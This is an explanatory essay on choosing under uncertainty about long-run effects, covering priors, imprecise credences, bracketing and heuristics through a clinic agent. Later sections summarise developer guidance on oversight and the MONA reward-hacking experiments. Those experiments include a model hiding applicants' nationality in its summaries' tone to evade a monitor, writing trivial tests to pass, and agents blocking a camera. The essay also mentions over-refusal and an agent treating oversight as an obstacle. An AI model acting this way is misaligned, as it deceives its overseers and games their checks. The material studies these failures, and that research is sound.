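- Research on dangerous pathogens could help to prevent pandemics, but the pathogens could also escape from a laboratory.
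- A cautious AI developer that races ahead of careless rivals could bring about dangerous systems before anyone knows how to make them safe.

Researchers can check a bednet charity's record for side effects, but they have no such record for geoengineering. Friederich notes that even small trials of geoengineering might weaken governments' resolve to cut emissions.

Friederich doesn't claim that these efforts do more harm than good, and accepts that the stakes may justify them. But they could backfire, and that matters for the estimates in the previous section. Tarsney's comparison and Greaves and MacAskill's figures for AI safety are both based on the assumption that the money lowers the risk of catastrophe. If it might raise the risk instead, a larger future increases the possible loss as well as the possible gain. Even when an effect is sure to persist, the agent still needs to know whether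 it is good or bad.

### What this means when forecasts lose accuracy

When a projection is noisy, the agent pulls its estimate towards the prior, but under complex cluelessness the agent doesn't know what the prior should be.

Suppose an analyst projects that the training programme's effects on migration and politics will be worth 12 units in every future year. On one reasonable reading of history, such effects usually add 5 units a year, and on another they usually subtract 5. The table uses the earlier formula, m + (s − m)/(1 + at), where s is the projection, m is the prior mean and *a* is 0.1.

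| Year | Weight on the projection | Estimate if m = +5 | Estimate if m = 0 | Estimate if m = −5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 11.4 | 10.9 | 10.5 |
| 10 | 50% | 8.5 | 6.0 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 33% | 7.3 | 4.0 | 0.7 |
| 90 | 10% | 5.7 | 1.2 | −3.3 |

The choice of prior matters more as forecasts lose accuracy. In year 1 it hardly affects the agent's estimate, because the projection is accurate enough to outweigh it. By year 90 the prior determines whether the agent expects a benefit or a harm. The agent could learn how quickly to move towards its prior by measuring the noise more precisely, but this would not help it decide which prior to use.

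Distant effects fade from the calculation only in the column where m is zero, as in Webb's "washing out" model. Zero is a good assumption in simple cluelessness, where the matching stories justify it. In complex cluelessness, an agent that uses zero for lack of a better figure in effect assumes that the opposing reasons balance exactly.

The agent could instead give each prior a probability and take the average. The average is zero with 50% on each prior, +0.1 units a year with 51% on the favourable one, and −0.1 with 49%. If the effects last 1,000 years and the projection is too noisy to count, the total is a gain of 100 units at 51% and a loss of 100 at 49%, each as large as the value of the whole treatment option. No forecasting record could show whether 49% or 51% is the better figure.

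Greaves mentions a sceptical view that cluelessness poses no special problem, because a rational agent settles on some probability and maximises expected value as usual. Greaves accepts that this may be correct, but also explores the idea that the agent should have a set of probabilities instead of one. In *Simplifying Cluelessness*, Trammell (2019) tries to show without using such sets that cluelessness is more than a wide range of possible outcomes. Norcross's prisoners illustrate the difference. The outcome could vary by thousands of lives, but the choice is easy because the coin tosses fix the average.

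Records of past effects can narrow the prior when those effects have insensitive causes. If the clinic finds that migration and politics changed the yearly benefits of 30 similar programmes by between −1 and +1 units on average over eight years, it can reject both +5 and −5 as prior means for those years. To reject them for year 90, it would also have to argue that the pattern will continue.

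## Decision rules for effects of unknown sign

An agent that can't tell whether an act's distant effects are good or bad still has to choose. It can settle on one probability and maximise expected value, keep a set of probabilities, leave out the doubtful effects, or follow a simple procedure. These rules can lead to different choices in the same situation, and each requires the agent to supply something its evidence doesn't provide.

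Suppose the clinic can open an outpost in either a northern or a southern valley. The northern outpost would do 1 unit more good for patients over the next few years. The choice will also affect where families settle and which party gains support, perhaps for generations. The view of these distant effects most favourable to the north adds 10 units to its expected lead, and the least favourable view subtracts 10. The north's total expected lead is therefore between −9 and +11 units.

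### Settling on a single probability

The agent could give the favourable view a probability q and the unfavourable view 1 − q. The north's expected lead is then 1 + 10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 9, so the agent should choose the north if q is above 45%. The philosopher John Broome recommends this approach for climate policy, with best guesses where the evidence is thin, because expected value theory is "very well founded". The approach always produces an answer. An agent that plans ahead with a single set of probabilities can still be unlucky, but it will never make a series of trades that leads to an outcome it knew from the start was worse than what it had.

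One defence of this rule treats complex cluelessness as only a fragile belief, meaning one that new evidence would easily change. An agent that puts q at 50% today might expect a month's study to move it to 40% or 60% with equal probability. This is a reason to do the study rather than give up on probabilities. Without the study, the agent chooses the north and expects a lead of 1 unit over the south. If the study moves q to 60%, the agent still chooses the north, with an expected lead of 3. If it moves q to 40%, the agent chooses the south and avoids an expected loss of 1. The study therefore raises the average gain over always choosing the south from 1 unit to 1.5, so it is worth half a unit. Measuring the near difference more precisely would be worth nothing unless the result might favour the south.

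But a fragile probability need not be arbitrary. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, recounts an example in which someone draws a coin from an urn where each biased coin is matched by one equally biased towards the other side. A few tosses could change your estimate a lot, but before any tosses the probability of heads is clearly 50%, because the urn is symmetrical. Nobody has found a similar symmetry in the effects of migration and politics. The clinic's evidence gives no reason to prefer 50% to 44%, and at 44% the outpost would go in the south.

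Thorstad and Mogensen (2020), in *Heuristics for clueless agents*, argue that maximising expected value can make choices arbitrary. If getting up early has a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of preventing some future catastrophe and sleeping in has a 10⁻¹⁴ chance, an expected-value maximiser should presumably sleep in. But no person can tell such probabilities apart, so the choice would depend on a whim. Averaging over several candidate figures doesn't solve the problem. An agent equally confident in 30% and 70% has in effect adopted 50%, and it has no better reason for that equal confidence than for choosing 50% directly.

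This rule ignores distant effects completely only when q is exactly 50%, because they then average to zero. At any other q between 45% and 55%, they count but are too small to outweigh the near difference.

### Keeping a set of probabilities

An agent can instead keep every probability that its evidence allows, which philosophers call imprecise credences. The agent is then like a committee whose members each assign q a definite value, from 0 to 100%. Under the maximality rule, the agent may choose an act unless every member gives the same alternative a higher expected value. Some members favour the north and others the south, so the agent may choose either.

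Other rules use the same set differently. Suppose the clinic can also split its staff between the valleys, which gives the average of the other two results, minus half a unit for the extra travel.

| Rule | What the agent may choose |
|---|---|
| Maximality: no single alternative is better for every member | North, south or split |
| Liberal: at least one member thinks it best | North or south |
| Conservative: every member thinks it best | Nothing |
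| Best worst case | South |
| Best average of the worst and best cases | North |

No member considers splitting the staff the best option, but neither alternative is better according to all of them. Mogensen still considers maximality too plausible to rule out, because it doesn't impose a preference where the committee disagrees. Thorstad and Mogensen find fault with all the usual rules. The liberal rule permits almost anything, the conservative rule often forbids everything, and the last two rules leave out the members in between.

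#### Why two charities may have no ranking

Mogensen argues that maximality leaves us unable to rank even two very different charities. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 on average to grant a wish to a critically ill child. For one boy who had completed treatment for leukaemia, it arranged a day as Batman's sidekick in San Francisco. The Against Malaria Foundation could save a young child's life for about $4,500, on GiveWell's 2018 estimate. The argument has three steps:

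1. On any reasonable probabilities, long-run effects account for nearly all of the expected difference between the two donations.
2. The evidence about those effects is so incomplete that a reasonable set includes some probabilities on which Make-A-Wish does more good.
3. Under maximality, a donor who cares only about doing the most good may therefore give to either.

The second step draws on Greaves's doubts about how bednets affect population and the risk of human extinction. Mogensen adds that studies disagree about whether lower child mortality leads parents to have fewer children by enough to offset the lives saved, and that even a tiny change in the risk of extinction would matter more than one child's life. Mogensen expects the same problem with other health charities, and doubts that projects aimed at the far future escape it, because nobody has good evidence that those projects work.

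One reply is that the set of probabilities need not be so wide. Mogensen admits that nobody can prove it must be this wide, and is inclined to believe the usual ranking of the charities. But it is difficult to find a decision rule that supports the ranking without understating our uncertainty. Greaves and MacAskill take no position on whether valuations may or must be imprecise, but they doubt that any reasonable set includes probabilities on which $100 spent on AI safety saves only 0.001 lives. Kollin, Clifton and colleagues consider this overconfident in *Bracketing Cluelessness* (2025), because attempts to prevent a catastrophe can backfire.

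Adding more options may also help rule out donating to Make-A-Wish. If bednets do harm by increasing the population, family planning programmes might do more good than either charity. If on each forecast some option does better than granting wishes, the liberal rule forbids the donation, although maximality may still permit it. Mogensen notes this possibility but doubts that we can identify alternatives without harmful side effects.

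A more basic objection is that the rule is too permissive to be useful. Thorstad and Mogensen point out that the liberal rule would allow a clueless agent to spend the day poisoning pigeons in the park instead of going to work, and maximality permits everything the liberal rule does. *Brief notes on key limitations in Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness* adds that Mogensen never directly shows why maximality is better than trusting one's informal judgement, as most people do.

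#### Refusing a certain gain

The philosopher Adam Elga devised two bets that show how an agent using a set of probabilities can pass up a sure gain. Bet A pays $15 if a claim is false and loses $10 if it is true. Bet B pays $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Taking both guarantees a $5 gain. But bet A has a positive expected value only if the claim's probability is below 60%, and bet B only if it is above 40%. If the agent's set runs from below 40% to above 60%, maximality allows it to refuse each bet. An agent with a single probability would always take at least one.

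The clinic's agent could make a similar mistake by swapping the northern outpost for the southern one, and then swapping the southern one for a northern outpost half a unit worse than the original. Every member of the committee would consider the final outpost worse than the original, even though neither swap looks worse to all of them. Kollin and colleagues favour a remedy from the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz, in which the agent compares whole plans before starting. It then rejects any plan that every member considers worse than another it could carry out.

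To use maximality, an agent must choose the limits of its set of probabilities and a way to select among the permitted acts. The limits can be as arbitrary as a single probability, but they matter only when moving them would make every probability in the set favor the same act. The way of selecting can matter more, because an agent that always picks the permitted act with the best near-term effects ignores distant effects whenever the probabilities favor different acts.

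### Setting aside the effects in doubt

Kollin and colleagues turn that habit into a principle called bracketing. The agent sets aside the consequences about which it is clueless and bases its decision on the rest. It groups consequences by whom they affect. In the simpler version, bottom-up bracketing, it leaves out everyone for whom it can't tell which act is better, then adds up the effects on everyone else. The clinic's agent would leave out the people affected in the distant future, keep the present patients, and choose the north.

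The same method ranks the two charities. In Kollin and colleagues' example, donating bednets gives one child 10 units of benefit, and granting a wish gives another child 1. Future people gain 50 units, or lose 100 if resources run out. The chance that resources run out is 30% if the donor grants the wish, but could be anywhere from 30% to 80% if the donor buys bednets. With future people included, the wish has an expected value of 6 units and the bednets between −60 and 15, so maximality permits either. Bracketing leaves out the effects on future people, so it ranks the bednets higher, at 10 units against 1.

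Bottom-up bracketing can favor a plan that does much less good in total when effects on different people are linked. Suppose a new road will reach one of two villages, East or West, and nobody can say which. Plan A gives 10 units to the village that gets the road and 1 unit to the clinic's present patients. Plan B gives 20 units to the village that doesn't get the road. Wherever the road goes, plan B does more good in total, by 20 units to 11. But the agent can't tell which plan is better for East or for West, so it leaves both villages out of the comparison and chooses plan A because of the 1 unit for the clinic's patients.

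Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer top-down bracketing. The agent looks for the largest groups of beneficiaries for which one act is clearly better, and chooses that act if it is the same for all of these groups. In the road example, plan B is clearly better for everyone taken together, so the agent chooses it. For the outpost, the largest such group is the present patients, so the agent still chooses the north. *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026) instead presents the simpler version as a "person-centered response" to cluelessness.

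#### What the rule depends on

The philosopher Brian Hedden objects to such rules because being unable to compare how good two acts are for someone is different from knowing that they are equally good. If the effects on future people were exactly balanced, one extra unit of benefit to present patients would make one act better. But the agent doesn't know that they are balanced, so it isn't clear why one unit should determine the choice. Kollin and colleagues reply that this objection assumes a particular theory of how reasons combine. They argue that bracketing is justified because it gives sensible answers in cases of cluelessness.

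Those answers depend on how the agent divides the beneficiaries. Suppose the distant effects of the northern outpost are a gain of 0 to 10 units for families who move there and a loss of 0 to 10 for the residents they crowd out. The total still lies between −10 and +10, but the north is now clearly better for the movers and the present patients together, and clearly worse for the residents. These results conflict, so top-down bracketing gives no answer. Bottom-up bracketing removes nobody and gives no answer either. Kollin and colleagues suggest dividing consequences by place and time instead of by person, partly because our acts change who is born, but the agent still has to choose the boundaries.

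The choice also depends on the edges of the set. If the distant difference were between −10 and −2 units, the agent would choose the south, because the total would be negative on every view. If it were between −10 and +0.1, the agent would set the distant effects aside and choose the north. A remote chance of a tiny benefit can therefore lead the agent to ignore a large possible harm.

Bracketing can also rank three plans in a cycle, with each plan above one of the others and below the other. The table gives each plan's benefits for present patients, for future residents if a new road is built, and for future residents if it isn't. The agent has no idea whether anyone will build the road.

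| Plan | Present patients | Future residents, with road | Future residents, without road |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| B | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 20 |

When the agent compares A with B, or B with C, it can't tell which is better for future residents, so it ranks them by their effects on present patients. This puts A above B, and B above C. But with or without the road, C does more good in total than A, so the agent ranks C above A.

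Someone could exploit this. Suppose the agent has plan A and knows it will be offered a slightly worse version of A, then B, then C. Reasoning backwards, it sees that it would swap A for C at the end, so it would take B when offered. It ranks the worse version of A above B, so it accepts the worse version immediately, although it could have kept A.

Kollin and colleagues avoid this by comparing whole plans, as with maximality. The agent first discards the plans that full expected value rules out on every probability in its set. This leaves B and C, and the agent then uses bracketing to choose B. This prevents the loss, but the agent has to accept B even though bracketing ranks the worse version of A above it. Kollin and colleagues also suspect that their method may fail to recommend gathering information when it obviously should. An agent that has set the distant effects aside might see no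 value in the study that would have helped the clinic learn more about them.

Bracketing can take the distant future into account. The clinic's agent would count the harm from a drum of toxic waste that will leak in 30 years if it knows the leak would be harmful overall, but it would ignore an effect next month if it couldn't tell whether that effect was good or bad. Kollin and colleagues still expect the rule to favour near-term projects, because we are usually more clueless about later effects.

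### Possibilities nobody has thought of

So far we have assumed that the agent can list the distant effects, even if it can't weigh them. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that the larger problem is unawareness, our inability to conceive of many of the futures that matter. An expected value covers only the possibilities that someone has listed. An intuitive estimate might allow for the others, but DiGiovanni sees no reason to trust that it does so precisely enough. DiGiovanni concludes that once we include these other possibilities, someone who cares impartially about all consequences can't say which strategy is better.

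Kollin, who wrote the bracketing paper with DiGiovanni and others, uses a single item, the catch-all, to represent every possibility the agent hasn't thought of. Suppose the agent has established that the listed distant effects favour the northern outpost by 5 units. It gives the catch-all a probability of 10%, and can say only that the average difference between the outposts in that case would be between −100 and +100 units. The expected difference in distant effects is 0.9 × 5 plus something between −10 and +10, so it lies between −5.5 and +14.5. The agent no longer knows its sign, even though it was sure about every effect on its list.

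This result depends on the range of −100 to +100, which is as hard to justify as a single probability. A critic could also object that if we know nothing about the missing possibilities, we have no reason to expect them to favour either valley, so they should cancel out, as in simple cluelessness. But we do know something about them, because people have often discovered considerations that reversed an earlier judgement about what does good, and our lists may be systematically incomplete. Neither side has a measurement that would settle how wide the range should be.

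Unawareness is also a problem for bracketing. If the catch-all includes effects on present patients that could be large enough to reverse the near difference of 1 unit, the agent would have to set those patients aside too and would have no basis for a decision. Bracketing therefore works best when the near effects are familiar and well measured.

### Simple procedures for clueless agents

Thorstad and Mogensen shift the question from which act is best to how an agent should make up its mind. They argue that an agent can choose rationally by a good procedure even when it can't work out which act has the highest expected value. In their view, the right procedure depends on the stakes:

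- Someone with a billion dollars to give away should gather a lot of evidence and build detailed models of the long-term effects of projects meant to have them.
- Someone with $500 should let a better-informed organisation decide, or make a quicker comparison with simpler models.
- Someone deciding whether to get out of bed should think briefly about the next few hours.

One reason for using simple procedures, or heuristics, is that analysis takes time. Modelling how getting up early might affect the next thousand years would make you several years late for work. Another is that considering more information can make a prediction worse. If you predict how many miles a car will last from its make, model and design, adding the driver's weight will probably make your predictions less accurate, because the statistical model will pick up accidental patterns in the data. Statisticians express this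 as

expected error = irreducible error + bias² + variance

Bias is a tendency to miss in one direction, and variance is how much the predictions change when you fit the model to different data. A simpler model usually has more bias but less variance.

For the outpost, suppose the true distant difference is typically about 10 units in either direction and averages zero, but the agent's estimate of it is typically off by 30. Ignoring the distant effects gives an average squared error of 100, while including the raw estimate gives 900. Shrinking the estimate properly reduces the error to 90, which is only slightly better than ignoring the distant effects.

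This depends on the average being zero. If distant effects favour the south by 5 units on average, an agent that ignores them will always choose the north and usually be wrong. It could discover this bias by comparing predictions with results, but Thorstad and Mogensen acknowledge that nobody has observed the long-run results. The online post *Why expect “heuristics” to be robust to unknown unknowns?* therefore questions whether success with ordinary decisions is evidence about effects on the far future.

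The agent must also judge the stakes before it has analysed the decision. As with thresholds for small risks, it should judge the stakes of its whole policy, because a small bias in the procedure could add up if the agent's copies choose sites for 10,000 outposts. An agent that uses heuristics in this way ignores distant effects in minor decisions but not in major ones, so it still needs some rule for effects of unknown sign in major decisions.

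### Doing well enough in many scenarios

Robust satisficing is a rule for those larger decisions. *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) describes it as deciding what outcome would be good enough, then choosing the option that achieves it under the widest set of circumstances. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) examines a version developed at RAND, an American research organisation. Analysts there use computers to simulate many possible futures and look for policies that perform acceptably in most of them. In one study, Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, subsidies for energy-efficient technology, and a combination of the two, using 1,611 combinations of assumptions about the economy and the climate. The combined policy could work better than the tax alone under some conditions, such as when people can learn about a new technology by adopting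 it.

The clinic's agent could consider 21 scenarios, in which the distant effects change the northern outpost's total by −10, −9 and so on up to +10 units. If we count the southern outpost's total as zero in each scenario, the northern outpost's total runs from −9 to +11. The table shows how the choice depends on what the agent considers good enough.

| What counts as good enough | North succeeds in | South succeeds in | Choice |
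|---|---|---|---|
| A total of at least −5 | 17 scenarios | 21 scenarios | South |
| A total of at least +1 | 11 scenarios | 0 scenarios | North |
| A total within 5 units of the better outpost | 17 scenarios | 15 scenarios | North |

RAND's analysts often judge options by regret, the gap between an option's result and the best result available in the same scenario. Mogensen and Thorstad argue against this use of regret. They also found no guidance from the analysts on how small the gap should be, so the decision-maker apparently has to set the limit.

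Counting each scenario equally also in effect treats them all as equally likely, which brings back the probabilities that the rule was supposed to avoid. Adding three more pessimistic scenarios to the last row would give the south 18 successes to the north's 17 and reverse the choice. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that the agent might avoid assigning these probabilities by counting probability distributions instead of scenarios. Exactly one scenario will come true, but an imprecise set need not contain a correct distribution, so the share of distributions that favour an act isn't a probability. They are unsure how convincing this argument is.

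Voting theory provides an argument for choosing the option that is most often good enough, rather than the one that is most often best. Suppose 40% of voters want a carbon tax alone and 60% want a tax combined with subsidies. If the ballot lists two similar combinations, the 60% may split evenly between them, and the tax alone wins with 40% against 30% for each combination. This is much less likely if people can vote for every option they find acceptable. Similarly, an agent that counts how often each option is best can reject a good plan because its list contains two versions of it. Counting how often each option is good enough usually avoids this.

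Robust satisficing can still lead an agent to accept a needless loss. If a northern outpost is worse than the original in every scenario but meets the standard in just as many, the rule ranks the two equally. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest using the rule only to narrow the choice, then removing any option that another one dominates.

The agent ignores distant effects if its standard covers only near results, or if those effects never change whether an option meets the standard. Mogensen and Thorstad also point out that nobody can yet show from experience that the rule works over the long run, because the policies chosen with it are too recent. If the clinic uses the rule, someone other than the agent should set the scenarios and the standard before seeing which outpost the rule would select.

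## What an agent should do beyond the reach of its forecasts

When an agent's forecasts show no skill at some horizon, it can follow a rule that people set in advance, take a step it can undo, wait for information, or ask the people responsible instead of guessing. Each of these options is better than a guess only under certain conditions, and each still requires some forecasting.

### Four alternatives to guessing

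A rule is better than a guess when it draws on more experience than the agent has. The clinic might require every vaccine fridge to be serviced twice a year. An agent with a six-month planning horizon can't see that a missed service will lead to a breakdown in month ten, but whoever wrote the rule had seen many fridges fail. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the document Anthropic uses to shape its Claude models, says rules also make sense when mistakes are so serious that predictability matters most, when the agent's judgement may not be sound, or when the lack of a firm commitment would encourage manipulation. But a rule can do harm in a situation its writers didn't foresee, as a limit of one visit per patient per week could during an epidemic.

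A step the agent can undo may be worth taking even when nobody knows whether its effects are good or bad. Suppose a clinic's new shift pattern will either add 10 units of benefit a year for ten years or subtract 10, with even odds. Committing to it for ten years is worth nothing on average. If the clinic can drop it after one year, it gains 100 units half the time and loses 10 the other half, an average gain of 45. The option to stop helps only if the effects appear while the clinic can still change course. A one-year trial of burying toxic waste would not reveal that the drums start to leak after 30 years. Some steps that can formally be reversed are also hard to undo in practice, such as opening a new outpost that nurses have sold their homes to move to.

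Waiting makes sense when the information will arrive in time and could change the choice. With weights of 1/(1 + at), the clinic's training programme is worth 128 units if *a* is 0.1 and 73 if *a* is 0.3, against 100 for treatment. If the clinic considers both values equally likely, training is worth 100.5 units on average. If a study first showed which value is right, the clinic would choose training if *a* is 0.1 and treatment if *a* is 0.3, for an average of (128 + 100)/2 = 114 units. The study is therefore worth up to 13.5 units, and the clinic should wait for it unless the delay would reduce the benefits by more than about 12%. Waiting can't help with the programme's effect on politics in 90 years' time, because the clinic has to decide long before that evidence exists.

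Asking other people helps when they have information the agent lacks or the right to make the choice. The clinic's board may know that a nearby hospital is about to close, and it has the right to decide how much risk patients should bear. But the board probably can't predict year 20 any better than the agent can. The specialists in Tetlock's study predicted hardly better in their own field than outside it. Questions also take people's time, and Askell and colleagues consider it a fault to check in more than necessary on simple tasks. When little is at stake and the agent can't easily do any of these things, it may as well guess.

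### What developers tell their models

Askell and colleagues describe a Claude model that, during a task, finds evidence that the company it is working for is committing massive fraud. Before acting alone, the model would have to be right that the evidence is conclusive, that intervening is the best response, that the benefits outweigh the risk of a mistake, and that the situation is outside its normal role. If it had an independent 80% chance of being right about each, it would be right about all four only 41% of the time. The model may also lack context, be unable to check the facts, or be the target of deception.

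Askell and colleagues warn that a series of plausible steps can lead to a conclusion that would be harmful to act on. They want the model to keep a strong presumption in favour of conventional behaviour, and to act independently only when the evidence is overwhelming and the stakes are extremely high. If it departs from what people want, it should choose the most cautious option, such as raising concerns or declining to continue. Ideally it should do this before starting, because half-finished work can be worse than finishing or never beginning. These limits apply only to actions, so the model may still explore and discuss where a long chain of reasoning leads.

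In a few areas, such as helping to make biological weapons, no argument is supposed to change the model's behaviour, and a persuasive one should make the model more suspicious. An agent reasons in the same way if it knows that blunders are common and therefore trusts a projection of 60 units less than one of 12.

Askell and colleagues also ask the model to accept a somewhat worse expected outcome in exchange for less variance, especially in unfamiliar situations. This departs from maximising expected value. An agent following this advice might choose a guaranteed 100 units over an even chance of 60 or 150, which averages 105.

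OpenAI revised its Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models need good judgement for situations their instructions don't cover, but must remain faithful to human intent and oversight. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that a new section tells models to stay correctable, to reveal mistakes and risks, and not to evade monitoring, correction or shutdown. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that agents should fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling side effects.

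*OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the new Spec requires a model to minimise harm by staying within fixed safety limits and considering the results of its actions that it can foresee. That leaves open which consequences count as foreseeable. A developer could answer this by measuring, for each kind of question, how the model's skill falls as it forecasts further ahead. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as these documents describe.

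A commenter in the online discussion *Claude's new constitution* reports that some people prefer what they see as OpenAI's approach of training models simply to obey. They worry that a model with long-term goals can more easily conclude that it must subvert human control for the greater good. Anthropic guards against this by forbidding clear and substantial attempts to undermine its oversight of the model, however good the model's reasons seem. The two companies' approaches may also differ less now that OpenAI has organised its Spec around values.

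### MONA: short-run results and an overseer's judgement

Written guidance works only if the model follows it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, change what the model learns from instead. Designers often train an agent by rewarding its results, and the agent may learn to earn rewards in ways they didn't intend, which researchers call reward hacking. Some hacks take several steps, such as making a test easier and then passing it. Ordinary training encourages these because it credits each action with all the rewards that follow:

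r(0) + γr(1) + γ²r(2) + …

MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, credits the action only with

r(0) + A

where A is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this judgement without seeing what happens next. An agent therefore gains nothing from preparing a later hack unless the preparation itself looks useful to the overseer.

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in three experiments. In the first, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. It earned rewards for correct tests, whether or not they were thorough. With ordinary training, it learned to write trivial tests and poor programs that passed them. With MONA, it earned less reward, but its programs did better on a separate set of thorough tests. The researchers ran each kind of training ten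 times.

In the second test, the same model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone whether to approve the loan. The researchers had rigged the data so that nationality always matched the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow matched it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances as a cause for concern. A monitor looking for mentions of nationality detected almost nothing, with average penalties below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, this model's decisions became much less accurate. The MONA model's accuracy hardly changed, and its score was about as high as possible without using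 nationality. The researchers ran each method five times.

The third test varied the horizon. A simulated agent earned 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and lost 0.01 points per step. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. With accurate approval, an agent trained to look one step ahead pushed in one box, as intended. With longer horizons, agents learned to block the camera with one box so that they could push in both. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with large errors, there was a horizon at which it did so without learning to block the camera.

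#### What MONA costs

An agent trained with MONA can't learn good plans that its overseer fails to recognise. The Go program AlphaGo once played a move that experts took for a blunder and later called brilliant, and Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn. They prove that MONA finds the best plan if the approval is perfect. If the approval reflects how well a human expert would do from each new state, the agent does at least as well as the expert. With less than perfect approval, the agent will usually earn less reward than it would under ordinary training, and outside a contrived test some of that lost reward may be real benefit.

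Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because people could still detect and correct those systems' hacks. Models have become much more capable since then, so this advice may be out of date. MONA also can't prevent hacks that take a single step, such as hard-coding the expected answers into a program, and it still leaves the agent with a reason to impress the overseer.

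MONA moves the long-range forecast from the agent to the overseer without making it more accurate. An overseer who can't predict what training will achieve in year 20 will sometimes approve the wrong programme. Checking the approval against results to catch such mistakes can bring the hacking back. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the loan decisions that a fixed copy of the model went on to make, the agent again learned to signal nationality.

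Looking further ahead doesn't always get an agent more reward, even when reward hacking isn't a concern. Farquhar and colleagues construct a three-step problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead scores 91, the highest possible, and one that looks two steps ahead scores −91.

### Rules rest on forecasts too

One objection to these fallbacks is that someone has to predict that they will work. Askell and colleagues accept this, and defend the priority on human oversight because they expect a small loss if the model's values are good and a large benefit if those values are bad. They also admit that following the rule will sometimes be wrong, for example if undermining oversight were the only way to stop a biological attack.

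A forecast about a rule is often easier to check than a forecast about one act. A clinic can't tell whether skipping one service will break its fridge, but it can compare how often fridges break down at clinics that service them and at clinics that don't. This kind of check works less well for rules about catastrophes, which have few or no precedents. The case for those rules is that an agent would probably do worse by relying on its judgement at the time, when someone may be trying to manipulate it.

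### Using uncertainty selectively

An agent can also apply the label "too uncertain" selectively, using it only for effects that would be inconvenient to count. Suppose the training programme would draw staff away from a neighbouring district and do 8 units of harm a year there from year 6 to year 20. With *a* at 0.1, the programme's benefits are worth 128 units and the harm 54, which leaves 74, so the clinic should fund treatment. An agent that counted the benefits but dismissed the harm as speculative would fund the training instead.

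An agent should give benefits and harms the same weight when its forecasts of them are equally accurate, and it should set those weights before anyone knows which option they favour. A harm may deserve less weight if the agent's record shows that its forecasts of such harms are less accurate. The agent can check its weighting by reversing the sign of the effect. If it would have counted a gain of 8 units a year for the neighbouring district, it should also count a loss of that size.

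People can also misuse uncertainty by treating any conceivable harm as a reason to do nothing. Askell and colleagues criticise models that refuse reasonable requests by citing possible but highly unlikely harms, and they say that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe.

### When many copies act alike

Some effects seem negligible because each agent contributes so little. If each unnecessary antibiotic prescription does 0.0005 units of harm by making bacteria more resistant, an agent that ignores effects below 0.001 units will never count that harm. Five million of these prescriptions would do 2,500 units of harm, 25 times the benefit of the clinic's whole treatment option.

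Copies of the same model also tend to make the same mistakes. If 10,000 agents each misjudge an effect by 1 unit, the total is off by 10,000 units when they all make the same error, but typically by only about 100 when their errors are independent, because independent errors mostly cancel.

Askell and colleagues therefore suggest that a model imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message, and choose the best response to all of them. They think some requests are so dangerous that the model should refuse even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer. The same exercise works for delayed effects. The clinic's agent should ask what would happen if every copy in its position did the same, and ignore an effect only if the total is small. Multiplying one agent's effect by the number of copies may underestimate the total. One clinic that hires a nurse from its neighbour does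 little damage, but if every clinic's agent did this, the poorest districts could lose most of their staff.

### Signs of a badly set limit

A limit on how far ahead an agent reasons is probably too short if:

- harm that ordinary records could have predicted arrives soon after the planning horizon ends;
- the agent keeps postponing maintenance or plans to use up its stock in the last month;
- options that merely delay a cost keep coming out ahead of options that avoid it.

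It is probably too long, or gives distant effects too much weight, if:

- the agent proposes drastic or irreversible acts, mainly for the sake of speculative benefits;
- small changes in assumptions about the remote future reverse its choice;
- it repeatedly accepts losses now for gains that never arrive;
- it begins to treat human oversight as an obstacle to some greater good.

None of these signs is conclusive. A flood wall can be worth building even though it is large and permanent and may never be needed. An agent can also show signs of both kinds if it counts distant benefits but ignores distant harms.

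### The clinic's decision

The clinic can now choose between treatment and training. We assume that the projected 12 units a year from training already account for the risk of cancellation and the agent's own mistakes in running the programme, so the agent shouldn't subtract these again.

Knowing how far to trust the projection could be worth up to 13.5 units to the clinic, and a month's delay would do little harm, so the agent first asks the health ministry for the projections and five-year results of 100 earlier programmes. For every 10 units a projection was above average, the result was about 6.7 units above average. The agent should therefore give year-five projections a weight of 67%, which matches an *a* of 0.1. With a prior mean of zero, the training is worth 128 units.

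Treatment would be only as good as the alternative if the five-year weight were 54%. With the spreads assumed earlier, a weight measured from 100 programmes has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so the clinic can be fairly confident that the true weight is above 54%. With 30 programmes, the standard error would be about 9 points, and the clinic would have more reason to keep looking for evidence.

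The agent has less evidence about later years. Only 47 of the 128 units arrive in the first five years, and the other 81 depend on extending the curve beyond the last measured result. The curve gives years 6 to 20 an average weight of 45%, but training remains the better choice as long as the correct average weight for those years is at least about 30%.

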